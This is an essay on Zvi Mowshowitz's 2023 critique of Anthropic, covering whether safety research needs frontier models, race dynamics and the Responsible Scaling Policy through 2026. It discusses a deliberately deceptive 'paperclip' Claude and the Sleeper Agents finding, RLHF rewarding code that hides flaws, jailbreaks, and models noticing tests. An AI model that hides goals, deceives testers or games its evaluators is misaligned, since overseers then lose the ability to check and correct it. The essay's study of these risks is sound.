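# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Anthropic Observations" (2023) and the case for and against a safety-focused frontier lab

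## The post and the magazine profile it answers

"Anthropic Observations" is a blog post that the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published on 25 July 2023 about Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the AI model Claude. Anthropic's leaders think advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but they build it anyway, partly because they want careful people to be among its developers. Mowshowitz asks whether that makes the world safer. He does so by commenting on the reporter Dylan Matthews's profile of the company for Vox, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), published eight days earlier.

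Mowshowitz used to play the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, and has also worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and run a medical research company, MetaMed. He belongs to the rationalist community, a network of bloggers and readers long interested in the dangers of AI, and in 2023 he published a very long weekly digest of AI news.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody can check its work. In Vox, Matthews uses the term more loosely, to mean that AI systems "actually do what humans request of them". The difference matters because Mowshowitz worries most about systems too capable for people to check. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's lab DeepMind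 were all trying to build it in 2023.

The last term is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was then the usual way to train a chatbot to behave well. People rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second model to predict which answers people will like. They then train the first model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This makes the first model better at giving answers people rate highly, so the quality of its answers depends on how well the raters can judge them.

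### Anthropic in July 2023

In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, a New York Times profile, Roose (2023) reports that a group of OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Dario Amodei, who had led the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, became chief executive. His sister Daniela Amodei, who had overseen policy and safety at OpenAI, became president. They set the company up as a public benefit corporation, which they believed would let them pursue social responsibility alongside profit.

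Anthropic was still small, with 160 employees, but it was raising money fast. Kate Clark's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* reported in The Information in March 2023 that the venture firm Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment. In May Anthropic announced a $450 million round, also led by Spark, with Google and Salesforce's venture arm among the other investors. By July it had raised a total of $1.5 billion, according to Time. A funding document leaked in April showed that the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years.

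Claude 2 came out on 11 July and was the first version open to the general public. Anthropic reported a passing score of 76.5 per cent on the bar exam, and the model could take in about 75,000 words at once. Mowshowitz wrote about it two days later, before he had tried it. From Anthropic's published test results, he judged it a modest improvement on Claude 1.3, much better at coding but still behind OpenAI's GPT-4 there. Anthropic was therefore close to the frontier but a little behind OpenAI when he assessed it.

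Anthropic trained Claude partly with constitutional AI, a method it developed. As Roose describes it, developers give a model a written list of principles, and a second model judges how well the first follows them and corrects it. The 2023 list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. With this method, a model does much of the rating that people do in RLHF. Mowshowitz considers the two methods similar and expects neither to be enough for much more capable systems.

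### Two profiles in six days

Both profiles drew on unusual access to Anthropic, and they are easy to mix up. The Times published Roose's on 11 July, the day Anthropic released Claude 2, after he had spent several weeks at the company. Vox published Matthews's on 17 July.

Roose writes mainly about the mood in Anthropic's office, where he had expected optimism and found dread. One employee said that worrying about AI kept him awake at night, and another put the chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade at 20 per cent. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist, said that some at the company thought AGI, meaning a system as capable as a college-educated person, was perhaps five to ten years away. Roose also asked Amodei why Anthropic does not stop building powerful models if it is so afraid of them. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, had told Roose that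 stopping was the only responsible course for a developer who believed in the existential risk.

Amodei gave three answers. The practical one is that researchers need powerful models to study their safety problems, and that if a careful company never releases anything, the public will use someone else's less safe product. His technical answer is that the same advance often produces both the danger and the remedy. Constitutional AI, for instance, works only if the model understands language well enough to recognise that it is breaking one of its rules, and a model with that much understanding is also more capable of harm. His moral answer is a thought experiment in which everyone of good conscience refuses to build AI, so only people without such scruples build it.

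Roose found the moral answer the weakest, since it assumes that Anthropic's motives will stay pure as competition increases. That seems right, and the founders' history counts against the assumption. They say they left OpenAI because of that kind of drift. Still, Roose said he came away reassured by the company's anxiety.

Matthews spends more of his article on strategy. He opens with a meeting in which the researcher Evan Hubinger describes a plan to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude and see whether RLHF removes the deception. He reports Kaplan's view that safety research badly needs experiments on frontier models. And he gives a first look at the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without equity in Anthropic that would in time elect a majority of its board. Then he asks whether all this effort makes AI safer or only brings catastrophe closer. (Vox later revised the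 article. The version now online mentions an investment that Amazon made in September 2023, two months after Mowshowitz wrote.)

Mowshowitz gave the Times profile a single line in *AI #20*, his digest of 13 July, under a heading for people worried about AI killing everyone: "Anthropic employees are worried, reports New York Times." The next week, in *AI #21*, he said he had been away in Seattle and could not keep up with the news, and he held back four stories: Meta's release of Llama 2, the plans of Elon Musk's new company x.AI, a claim that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the Vox profile. He said they might get their own posts or move to a later digest. The Vox profile got its own post on 25 July, and Llama 2 got one the day after.

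Mowshowitz gave no reason for passing over the first article, even though Amodei's practical answer to Roose is more or less the claim that Mowshowitz attacks when Kaplan makes it to Matthews. He never directly addresses the moral answer. My best guess is that he responded to Matthews's article because, unlike the Times piece, it covered the deception experiment and the plan for the Trust, which gave him something specific to criticize.

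### What he had asked for on 13 July

Twelve days before the post, Mowshowitz had written down what would improve his opinion of the leading AI companies. The occasion was a question from Julian Hazell, who asked on Twitter what OpenAI could feasibly do that would count as a real positive sign. Connor Leahy, of the AI safety company Conjecture, replied with eight overlapping and rather drastic steps. Mowshowitz said in *AI #20* that even some of these would convince him, and that he would settle for considerably less. His own requests differed by company:

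- Anthropic: Amodei should speak more openly and explicitly in public about the risk of extinction. He should also call for serious restrictions on frontier models, or for other measures with some hope of working, instead of staying quiet and incremental in a way outsiders cannot observe.
- OpenAI: a change of alignment strategy or better engagement with critics of it, more exact statements about what would make the company stop pushing capabilities forward, and a loud commitment to a culture of safety.
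- DeepMind: an end to publishing research that makes AI more capable, franker public statements, and some reassurance that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would really be in charge if hard choices came.

Mowshowitz was open to persuasion on these requests, at least in OpenAI's case. Within days Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, gave him the engagement he had asked for by posting a long comment on his blog. Leike explained that his team aimed to work out how to make an AI that does machine-learning research trustworthy once one existed, not to build one itself. He expected such a system to be built anyway. In *AI #21* Mowshowitz called this "a huge positive update", "update" being the rationalists' word for changing one's estimate in the light of evidence. He still disputed the details for pages.

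The request to Anthropic is narrower than the other two. It covers only what the chief executive says in public and what he asks governments to do. It does not cover research, corporate structure or fundraising, which take up most of "Anthropic Observations".

### The order of the post and its verdict

Mowshowitz follows Matthews's article fairly closely, quoting passages and arguing with them. He begins with Hubinger's experiment, then turns to the claim that useful safety research needs experiments on frontier models, and therefore a company able to build them (the frontier-access thesis). He objects that today's best models may be too unlike the dangerous future ones for the results to carry over. He then discusses the fundraising and the worry that even a company in second place makes the leader hurry. The second half is about restraint. He welcomes the Trust but doubts how much power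 it will have in a real conflict. He considers Amodei's hope of a race to safety, in which one visibly careful company pushes its rivals to be careful too, and he criticizes Anthropic's stance on regulation. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and he asks why Anthropic has not adopted the same promise. He concludes by returning to the frontier-access thesis, which he clearly regards as the central problem.

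His overall judgement is mixed, but more favourable than that outline suggests. "The profile updated me positively on Anthropic," he writes. He calls the governance changes excellent. He takes it as a good sign that the company gave a reporter this much access and chose this particular reporter, and he thinks it helps that people there are so deeply worried.

Roose had already reported some of this, including weeks of access and a staff full of dread, and had got one line for it. Matthews added the Trust and, if it counts, Anthropic's choice of him as the reporter. I would put little weight on that choice, because he wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox close to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and it supplied many of Anthropic's early staff and investors. In the version of the article now online, Matthews discloses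 that the section takes grants from the foundation of James McClave, who had invested in Anthropic. Giving access to a sympathetic outlet is less risky than giving it to a hostile one, though Matthews did print the hard question about catastrophe.

Mowshowitz sets three complaints against these good signs. Anthropic's messaging and lobbying are too timid. Its idea of alignment seems to him to avoid the hard problems and rely on techniques he expects to fail. He had given a small example in *AI #20*, after users found ways to trick Claude 2 into ignoring its rules within days of its release. He thought it unfair to blame Anthropic, because no language model had ever resisted such tricks. But a really dangerous system would have to resist all of them, and patching each trick as it turns up would never achieve that. His greatest concern is that Anthropic was raising huge sums to train models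 meant to be the best in the world. He notes that the company describes this to the public as safety work but tells investors a different story, and he suspects the investors' version may prove to be the true one, whatever the founders would like to believe.

Anthropic won Mowshowitz over a little, but almost entirely with things that were not on his 13 July list of requests. The exception is that Amodei has "finally started to communicate more in public", which Mowshowitz welcomes without saying that any of it concerned extinction. He sees no movement on restrictions, the one policy change he had asked for, and writes that Anthropic has consistently failed to argue publicly for strict enough rules. He allows that it may be pursuing a longer-term political strategy out of sight, but says he can judge only what he observes.

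Amodei eventually spoke up at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, described for Fortune as a warning about AI's imminent risks. The essay mostly meets the first half of Mowshowitz's 2023 request, but falls some way short of the call for restrictions he wanted. Amodei accepts that governments will have to act to some extent, but wants rules that "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". He makes a conditional case for going further, saying there is a decent chance that much more significant action will eventually be needed. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before, and considered it "a mild positive update on Anthropic".

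## Whether safety research needs the most capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published four months before Mowshowitz's post, gives the fullest statement of the frontier-access thesis. It starts from the general view that scientists rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. In AI, that means training and testing models. Kaplan made much the same point to Matthews more bluntly, saying that fifteen years as a theoretical physicist had taught him that "theorists have no clue what's going on", though he immediately called this an oversimplification.

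A belief in experiments doesn't by itself require the biggest models. Anthropic accepts that small, cheap ones might have been enough, but thinks that in practice they aren't, because large models differ in kind from small ones and sometimes gain abilities suddenly as they grow. It adds four more specific reasons:

- Many of the most serious problems may arise only in models near human level, and researchers can do little about them without such models.
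- Some safety methods work only on large models. Constitutional AI is one. Another is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge.
- The worry is about future models, so researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to show this convincingly, and Anthropic expects that only large models can provide the evidence.

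All this supports working on large models, and Anthropic argues in a footnote that it also has to build them. Researchers can pay to query another company's model online, but some safety research involves retraining a model or studying its internal workings, and Anthropic says it has to develop its own models to do that.

### Why the argument may undercut itself

"The paradox at the heart of Anthropic" is Matthews's phrase. He means that a company founded to put safety first believes it must build advanced AI, raise a great deal of money to do so, and even ask a powerful model to deceive it. Mowshowitz takes over the phrase and applies it to a different problem, which is whether the research would work at all. His argument has three premises:

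1. Useful safety work needs frontier models, because weaker models teach researchers too little.
2. Today's frontier models are similar enough to the dangerous future ones for results to carry over.
3. The reason for believing the first premise is that models change in important ways as they become more capable, and this is also a reason to doubt the second.

Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's argument to threading a needle, because it works only if current models are advanced enough to be worth studying and the models just before them were not.

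Anthropic's own estimates make the problem look worse. In another footnote to the essay, Anthropic guesses that the best models of 2023 took about 50 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. It expects a further thousandfold increase over the next five years, which many of its staff feel could bring human-level performance on most tasks. By this measure, the models of 2023 were much closer to GPT-3 than to a human-level system. If GPT-3 was too primitive to teach anyone much about Claude 2, it is hard to see why Claude 2 would teach them much about a human-level system. (Computation is a crude measure of how much models differ, and the estimate leaves out improvements in training methods.)

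Mowshowitz cares less about the distance than about certain thresholds along the way. He names one, the point where an AI becomes smarter than the people who evaluate its output. Anthropic also recognises this threshold and explains it with chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's.

Suppose developers use RLHF to train models to write secure software. The first generation writes short scripts, and raters catch nearly every flaw, so training rewards secure code. The second generation writes whole applications, and raters still catch most flaws. The third generation writes programs that the raters can't follow, so they reward whatever looks secure to them. Training now makes the model better at writing code that looks secure, which could include hiding flaws. Tests on the first two generations would have shown RLHF working, but only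 because the raters could still judge the code.

Mowshowitz argues that a test on today's models can show that a method fails, or that it works for now, but can never give confidence that it will keep working. "Never" is too strong, because if a method works equally well on ten models of increasing size, there is some reason to expect it to work on an eleventh. But the trend is a poor guide when the eleventh is the first model that people can't check, which is the case Mowshowitz has in mind.

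### The paperclip experiment

The Vox profile opens with a planned experiment on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training while keeping a different goal. Hubinger planned to make a version of Claude with an ordinary goal that users knew about, such as giving helpful and harmless answers, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The secret goal was a joke about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI that cares only about making paperclips. The team would then apply standard RLHF and see whether the secret goal survived.

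Kaplan warned Hubinger not to assume that simple deception would survive training. It might disappear just because it is inefficient, which he thought would also be an interesting result. Hubinger agreed, but pointed out that if the deception did disappear, the team wouldn't know whether RLHF had worked or they had failed to make the model deceptive enough.

Mowshowitz takes Hubinger's caveat further, arguing that even a model trying its hardest to deceive won't do it as well as a more capable one could. One of the best ways to deceive a tester is to make the problem seem to disappear during the test. So if the paperclips vanish, RLHF may have removed the secret goal, the goal may have been planted too weakly to survive any training, or the model may have learned to hide it. If the paperclips stay, RLHF has failed. Mowshowitz supposes that the team went ahead because they thought RLHF was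 so hopeless that they could probably already show it failing.

Hubinger and colleagues published their results in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. Mowshowitz discussed the paper with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, and said its main lesson was that ordinary safety training could not remove hidden behaviour of this kind. By his reasoning, this is the more informative kind of result because it shows a method failing. How often a model would develop a secret goal that nobody planted is a separate question and is harder to study.

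Anthropic's plan for studying traits such as deception is in some tension with the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic says it will deliberately train these traits into small models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, and that it won't do this with models capable of serious harm. The precaution is sensible, but it means Anthropic expects to learn a lot about deception, one of the problems it worries about most, from models well below the frontier. Its answer is that researchers would start with small models, measure how a trait changes with size, and try to predict when it becomes dangerous, which brings back the problem of thresholds.

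David Krueger, a computer scientist then at the University of Cambridge, told Matthews that Anthropic had too much faith in what it could learn by testing advanced models. A system might be deceptive, or might have failures that are hard to trigger in any test. Better access to frontier models doesn't answer this objection, which would apply even if Anthropic could safely test the dangerous future model itself.

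Anthropic largely agrees about the difficulty. It says that if a model passes even very hard tests, the world may be in a very good position or one of the worst, and that researchers can hardly tell which using most methods. Its main hope is mechanistic interpretability, working out what a model is really doing from its internal calculations. This research needs full access to a model, which helps the case for building one. But in 2023, Anthropic's successes with language models had come from small ones. Researchers will eventually have to try the method on the largest models, but the essay doesn't show that they had run out of things to learn from smaller ones.

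### Aligning each generation in turn

Mowshowitz's post also appeared on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, where it drew only one substantive comment. The commenter guessed Anthropic would say that nobody knows how long each alignment method will keep working or how fast models will improve, so the company will keep building frontier models and aligning them as it goes. The commenter conceded that this argument assumes some chance of getting through by correcting mistakes step by step. Without that chance, the commenter thought Anthropic's approach was "pretty doomed" and OpenAI's largely was too.

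This is a good answer to the paradox as Mowshowitz states it. Researchers need to learn only enough from Claude 2 to align the next model, which then helps with the one after, rather than everything about aligning a human-level system. The usefulness of weaker models also becomes a matter of degree, because a model one generation back can be quite useful and one five generations back nearly useless. Anthropic can then believe that current models are worth studying and that better ones would be more useful to study.

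In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the argument that safety research can't get far until models are closer to the dangerous ones, and that it was already going better than five years earlier because researchers could see more clearly what they were dealing with. Mowshowitz compared this to the internet cartoon of a sweating man who can't decide between two red buttons, with one button saying that alignment can't progress without better capabilities and the other that it is already progressing well. He said nobody can hold both positions. They are compatible, however, if progress gets easier as models improve, and Wiblin's example suggests that it does. Mowshowitz also said later in the interview that there was plenty of meaningful alignment work to do, which suggests he didn't think existing models were too weak to learn from.

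The step-by-step plan still depends on the steps being small enough. In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's essay in March 2023, the company's staff gave reasons to expect a warning before things go badly wrong. Even the abrupt changes they had seen usually happened over a tenfold increase in computation. A model might also try to deceive people before it was any good at it, so researchers could catch a smaller or half-trained model trying. In the software example, a researcher who counted the flaws that raters missed would have seen the number rise in the second generation. The staff did not claim to be sure of this, and said that extremely abrupt changes remained possible.

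A critic in the same discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Models had gone from almost never adding three-digit numbers correctly to doing so 80 per cent of the time after only a slight increase in size, and nobody could explain why. If Anthropic expects its models to surprise it, the critic argued, it should stop making bigger ones and work out what anyone could have predicted about GPT-4 from GPT-3. This seems the most useful proposal in the exchange, because it would directly test whether results carry over from one generation to the next, and Anthropic could do it with its own past models.

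An Anthropic researcher later wrote in a strategy document that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. In response, the LessWrong user aysja asked why Anthropic needs to be at the frontier rather than just behind it. aysja accepted that access has some safety benefits but found no argument that they outweigh the drawbacks, and asked which of the planned projects a company slightly behind its rivals couldn't do. The projects included automated red-teaming, in which models search for ways to make other models misbehave.

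The 2023 essay doesn't answer this question. Constitutional AI needs a model that understands language well, but not the best model in the world. Anthropic warns that too much caution could leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier". That is a good argument against being years behind, but a weak one against being six months behind. Anthropic's best reply is probably that if new dangers appear first in the most capable models, researchers working six months behind will find them six months late, when other companies may already be selling those models. How much that delay matters depends on how fast models are improving, and in late 2026 they are improving very fast.

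### If alignment turns out to be hard

Anthropic says it doesn't know how hard alignment will be, and plans for three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as RLHF are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence and persuade the world to stop. Its staff said on LessWrong that their views averaged out to roughly equal odds for the three, and they called the resulting chance of about one in three for the pessimistic case terrifying.

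Learning from experiments looks weakest in the pessimistic case. Anthropic itself warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. aysja asks how anyone could then discover by experiment that such systems are uncontrollable without causing a catastrophe. Anthropic hopes to find out in time through interpretability or from small models that misbehave early, but neither is certain to work.

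A LessWrong commenter argued more broadly in 2024 that Anthropic's strategy goes well only in "a pretty narrow range of worlds", where safety is fairly easy and can roughly keep pace with capabilities. In other worlds, the evidence will probably be ambiguous. For instance, Claude 3 had seemed to notice that people were testing it, and nobody could say whether that mattered. A company with investors to satisfy will be tempted to interpret such a sign as harmless.

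Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, developed the point in *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025). He thinks Anthropic's leaders are reasonably sincere but disputes their assumptions. Safety methods that work when each model is slightly more capable than the last may fail once AI starts improving itself rapidly. Making an AI safe at that stage may require very precise thinking about abstract concepts such as goals and values, some of which philosophers have debated for thousands of years. Arnold suspects that this could take 10 to 30 years, however many people work on it, and that Anthropic's fast, experimental culture is badly suited to it.

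Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee speaking for himself, gave Arnold an improved version of the LessWrong comment from 2023. Thomas agreed that current methods won't work on an AI of unlimited power, but suggested that an AI with an IQ of 150 might help align one with an IQ of 155, in a way that people can see is good, and that the second might then help align the next. The process would only need to reach an AI capable enough to stop anyone else from building a reckless one, which would leave time to solve the rest.

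This partly answers Mowshowitz's threshold point, because people would no longer have to judge each new model unaided. But if the AI with an IQ of 150 is deceptively aligned, its help is useless or harmful, and each later model may inherit the problem. So the plan depends on aligning at least one model while people can still check it. Arnold called Thomas's argument "kind of reasonable" and said he hadn't seen the pessimists answer it thoroughly, but he remained quite worried.

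Arnold and Anthropic's staff disagree about how likely it is that a pause of 10 years or more will be needed. Arnold says that even a 15 per cent chance would make Anthropic's racing look crazy. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic engineer, agreed that 15 per cent would change his mind, but put the chance at about 5 per cent, and later at 2 to 5 per cent. If Hatfield-Dodds is right, Arnold says, it becomes unclear whether the danger from AI itself is greater than the danger of people misusing it. Neither number comes from an experiment, so the case for learning from frontier models depends partly on a guess about how hard alignment is, and experiments on those models may not settle the question in time.

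Mowshowitz's objection should weaken somewhat as models approach the dangerous level, because findings then have to generalize across a smaller gap in capability. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than Claude 2, so researchers should be able to learn more from them about a human-level system. But even a small final step may cross the threshold beyond which people can no longer check a model's work.

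If models kept working around their restrictions while people could still check them, that would be evidence against the plan to align each generation in turn, because the plan would be failing at the easier part. If only the most capable models worked around their restrictions, that would give some support to the view that safety research needs access to them, because researchers working on weaker models would have missed the problem.

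## Whether a careful competitor speeds up the race

Even if safety research needs frontier models, building them could do more harm than good by making other companies build theirs sooner. In 2023 Anthropic's leaders thought they had mostly avoided this problem. Matthews sums up their reasoning as "You can't cause a race if you're behind." OpenAI had released its models earlier and more often, so Anthropic's leaders considered their own work less risky and less likely to drive an arms race.

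### Coca-Cola and Pepsi

Matthews replies by comparing the labs to soft drink companies. Coca-Cola is comfortably ahead of Pepsi, but without Pepsi it would probably charge more, bring out fewer new products and spend less on advertising. So a company in second place can change how the leader behaves without overtaking it. Matthews expects Anthropic to answer that, unlike Pepsi, it isn't trying to overtake anyone, which should leave OpenAI free to slow down. He thinks a rival must still make OpenAI a little anxious, which may speed it up a little.

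Mowshowitz quotes the comparison with approval and asks how Anthropic plans to control the effect. He also points to the leaked funding document, which makes it hard to believe that Anthropic was content with second place. Anthropic wanted to spend most of the $5 billion on building frontier models, and told investors that whoever led the next wave might become impossible to catch. If they believe this, investors will want Anthropic to lead and rivals will speed up. Pepsi doesn't put this pressure on Coca-Cola, because neither company expects to win the market permanently within a few years.

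The comparison is also weaker because AI companies depend heavily on outside investors. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending a later Claude release, considers how those investors would respond to competition. If OpenAI alone had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices in a huge market. If several companies have comparable products, investors can't tell who will win, so they divide their money and expect lower profits. A strong second company might then leave the leader with less to spend on training. Both arguments assume that competition cuts profits, but Matthews concludes that the leader will work harder, while the LessWrong post concludes that it will have less money.

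Funding doesn't seem to have been very scarce. By autumn 2023 OpenAI had raised over $11 billion, and Anthropic up to $5.45 billion, counting everything Amazon might invest. A LessWrong commenter doubted that Anthropic had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise money. That seems right, though OpenAI might have raised more without a rival.

### The model Anthropic held back

The best evidence that Anthropic took the danger of a race seriously comes from 2022. Hatfield-Dodds told Matthews that by May of that year the company had built something as capable as ChatGPT but hadn't released it, because it didn't feel it could do so safely. Several employees also said they had feared contributing to an arms race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and quickly gained more than 100 million users. Claude had only hundreds of thousands when Anthropic opened it to the general public in July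 2023. Anthropic deserves credit for giving up a real commercial advantage.

It is less clear how much this slowed anyone down. A LessWrong commenter guessed, with about 30 per cent confidence, that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that this was a substantial reason for developing ChatGPT. Another user replied that Anthropic could have both put pressure on OpenAI and shown restraint, and ranked five options from least to most harmful: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that rivals hear about, showing it publicly, and releasing it. If the guess is right, Anthropic avoided the last two but not the third. Nobody in the exchange had direct evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew.

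Restraint of this kind may also be hard to repeat. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a former reporting fellow at Future Perfect, talked to Anthropic's staff and wrote a private assessment of working there. She accepted that a company can study the newest models without publishing anything, but worried that aiming for a reputation as a top AI lab gives Anthropic a direct incentive to release more advanced models. After Matthews's visit, Anthropic announced a deal to build Claude into Zoom's video-conferencing product. With customers like Zoom, it has more to lose by holding a model back than it did in 2022.

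### The race to safety

Amodei also expected competition to do some good. He told Matthews that no company wants to look like the unsafe one, so when one is conspicuously careful, the others invest more in safety. His example was mechanistic interpretability, which he saw OpenAI and DeepMind working on more. He hoped that eventually it wouldn't matter who was doing it best.

Anthropic can push rivals to be safer only if they respond to what it does and what they copy makes AI safer. Mowshowitz has reservations about both conditions, but writes that he is "happy to let Dario have this one". He suggests that OpenAI's new Superalignment team may be a partial success for this approach, but warns that the cause is very hard to establish. He also says the race has to aim at the right target.

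OpenAI's interpretability research shows how hard it is to isolate Anthropic's influence on other labs. In May 2023, OpenAI published research that used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. Its team had presented a draft at Anthropic a few weeks earlier, which suggests real contact between the two groups. But Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, had worked on interpretability at OpenAI before he left, and OpenAI had promoted the work on its homepage. OpenAI may therefore have been rebuilding something it lost when Anthropic's founders left.

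Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 is a better test. It was a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

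In a review of its own Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also introduced filters against bioweapons content that resemble Anthropic's. According to GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In a mostly critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) also credits Anthropic with getting the two rivals to develop frameworks.

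The timing has another explanation, however. Before the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, the organisers asked leading companies to set out policies of this kind. Anthropic may still deserve much of the credit, because it had been promoting the idea in British government circles. But its rivals would then have been responding to an official request, perhaps without worrying much about how they compared with Anthropic.

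In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive, Kaplan, telling Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds regular risk reports, outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

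Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high. This uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

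Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic retreat from its old policy openly than quietly. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called the old policy unworkable, though he still wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its promises. But Mowshowitz expects the retreat to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Under the old policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a danger threshold without similar safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk. He reads the new policy as allowing Anthropic to cross such a threshold first, unless others have explicitly committed to hold back.

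So rivals became more like Anthropic in publishing frameworks, while Anthropic moved closer to their position on pausing. The most likely reason is that a company can publish a framework and filter out bioweapons advice without losing its place in the market, but might lose that place if it paused for long. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force Anthropic to pause at some point, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026, the market probability of a pause was about zero.

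### What Anthropic promised about the frontier

The claim that Anthropic was too far behind to cause a race became hard to defend in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's published results put the model ahead of GPT-4 on standard tests, though Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 did somewhat better than the one in the comparison. Many people had believed that Anthropic would never release a model ahead of its competitors'. Mowshowitz remembered hearing many times that it wouldn't, but couldn't find a source.

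Two people then described private conversations with Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away thinking that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern had spoken to Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only its second-best models to the public. It would wait for someone else to release something better before catching up. The first two versions of Claude fit this policy.

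Anthropic's staff mostly denied that there had been a commitment. Some told a LessWrong user that holding back might have been the strategy in practice for a time, but was never an explicit policy. One researcher recalled that, before they joined, the approach was to think carefully about when to release models. When asked directly, Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that Claude 3 was noticeably beyond it. The scaling policy also offered a coherent reason for not tying Anthropic's releases to those of its rivals. If Anthropic judged each model by the harm it could do, a rival's reckless release would not be an excuse to follow.

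Nobody has produced a written promise from Anthropic not to push the frontier, so the case that it made a formal commitment is weak, but the case that it let people believe it had made one is much stronger. Moskovitz and Gwern formed similar impressions. Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong user, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company had committed not to push the frontier. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who had debated Arnold, conceded in 2026 that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more than the scaling policy in recruiting people concerned about safety. Mowshowitz says he shared the impression and that Anthropic should have known how many people were making major decisions because of it.

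Gwern saw no direct contradiction between what Amodei told investors and what he told the safety community, because a company could keep its best model private and still be too far ahead for anyone to catch. But keeping the model private would have reduced only the pressure from public releases, and rivals who knew how far ahead Anthropic was would still have had a reason to hurry.

### Anthropic in November 2026

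Anthropic is no longer behind in any obvious sense. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked the company's newest public model first in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026). Anthropic went public the same month, selling 980 million shares at $83 each in its base offering. The sale raised about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026), roughly 16 times the sum that had worried Mowshowitz.

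Anthropic is also speeding up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was accelerating research there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

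Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz asked about this kind of restraint in 2023, although any company protecting its trade secrets would have done much the same.

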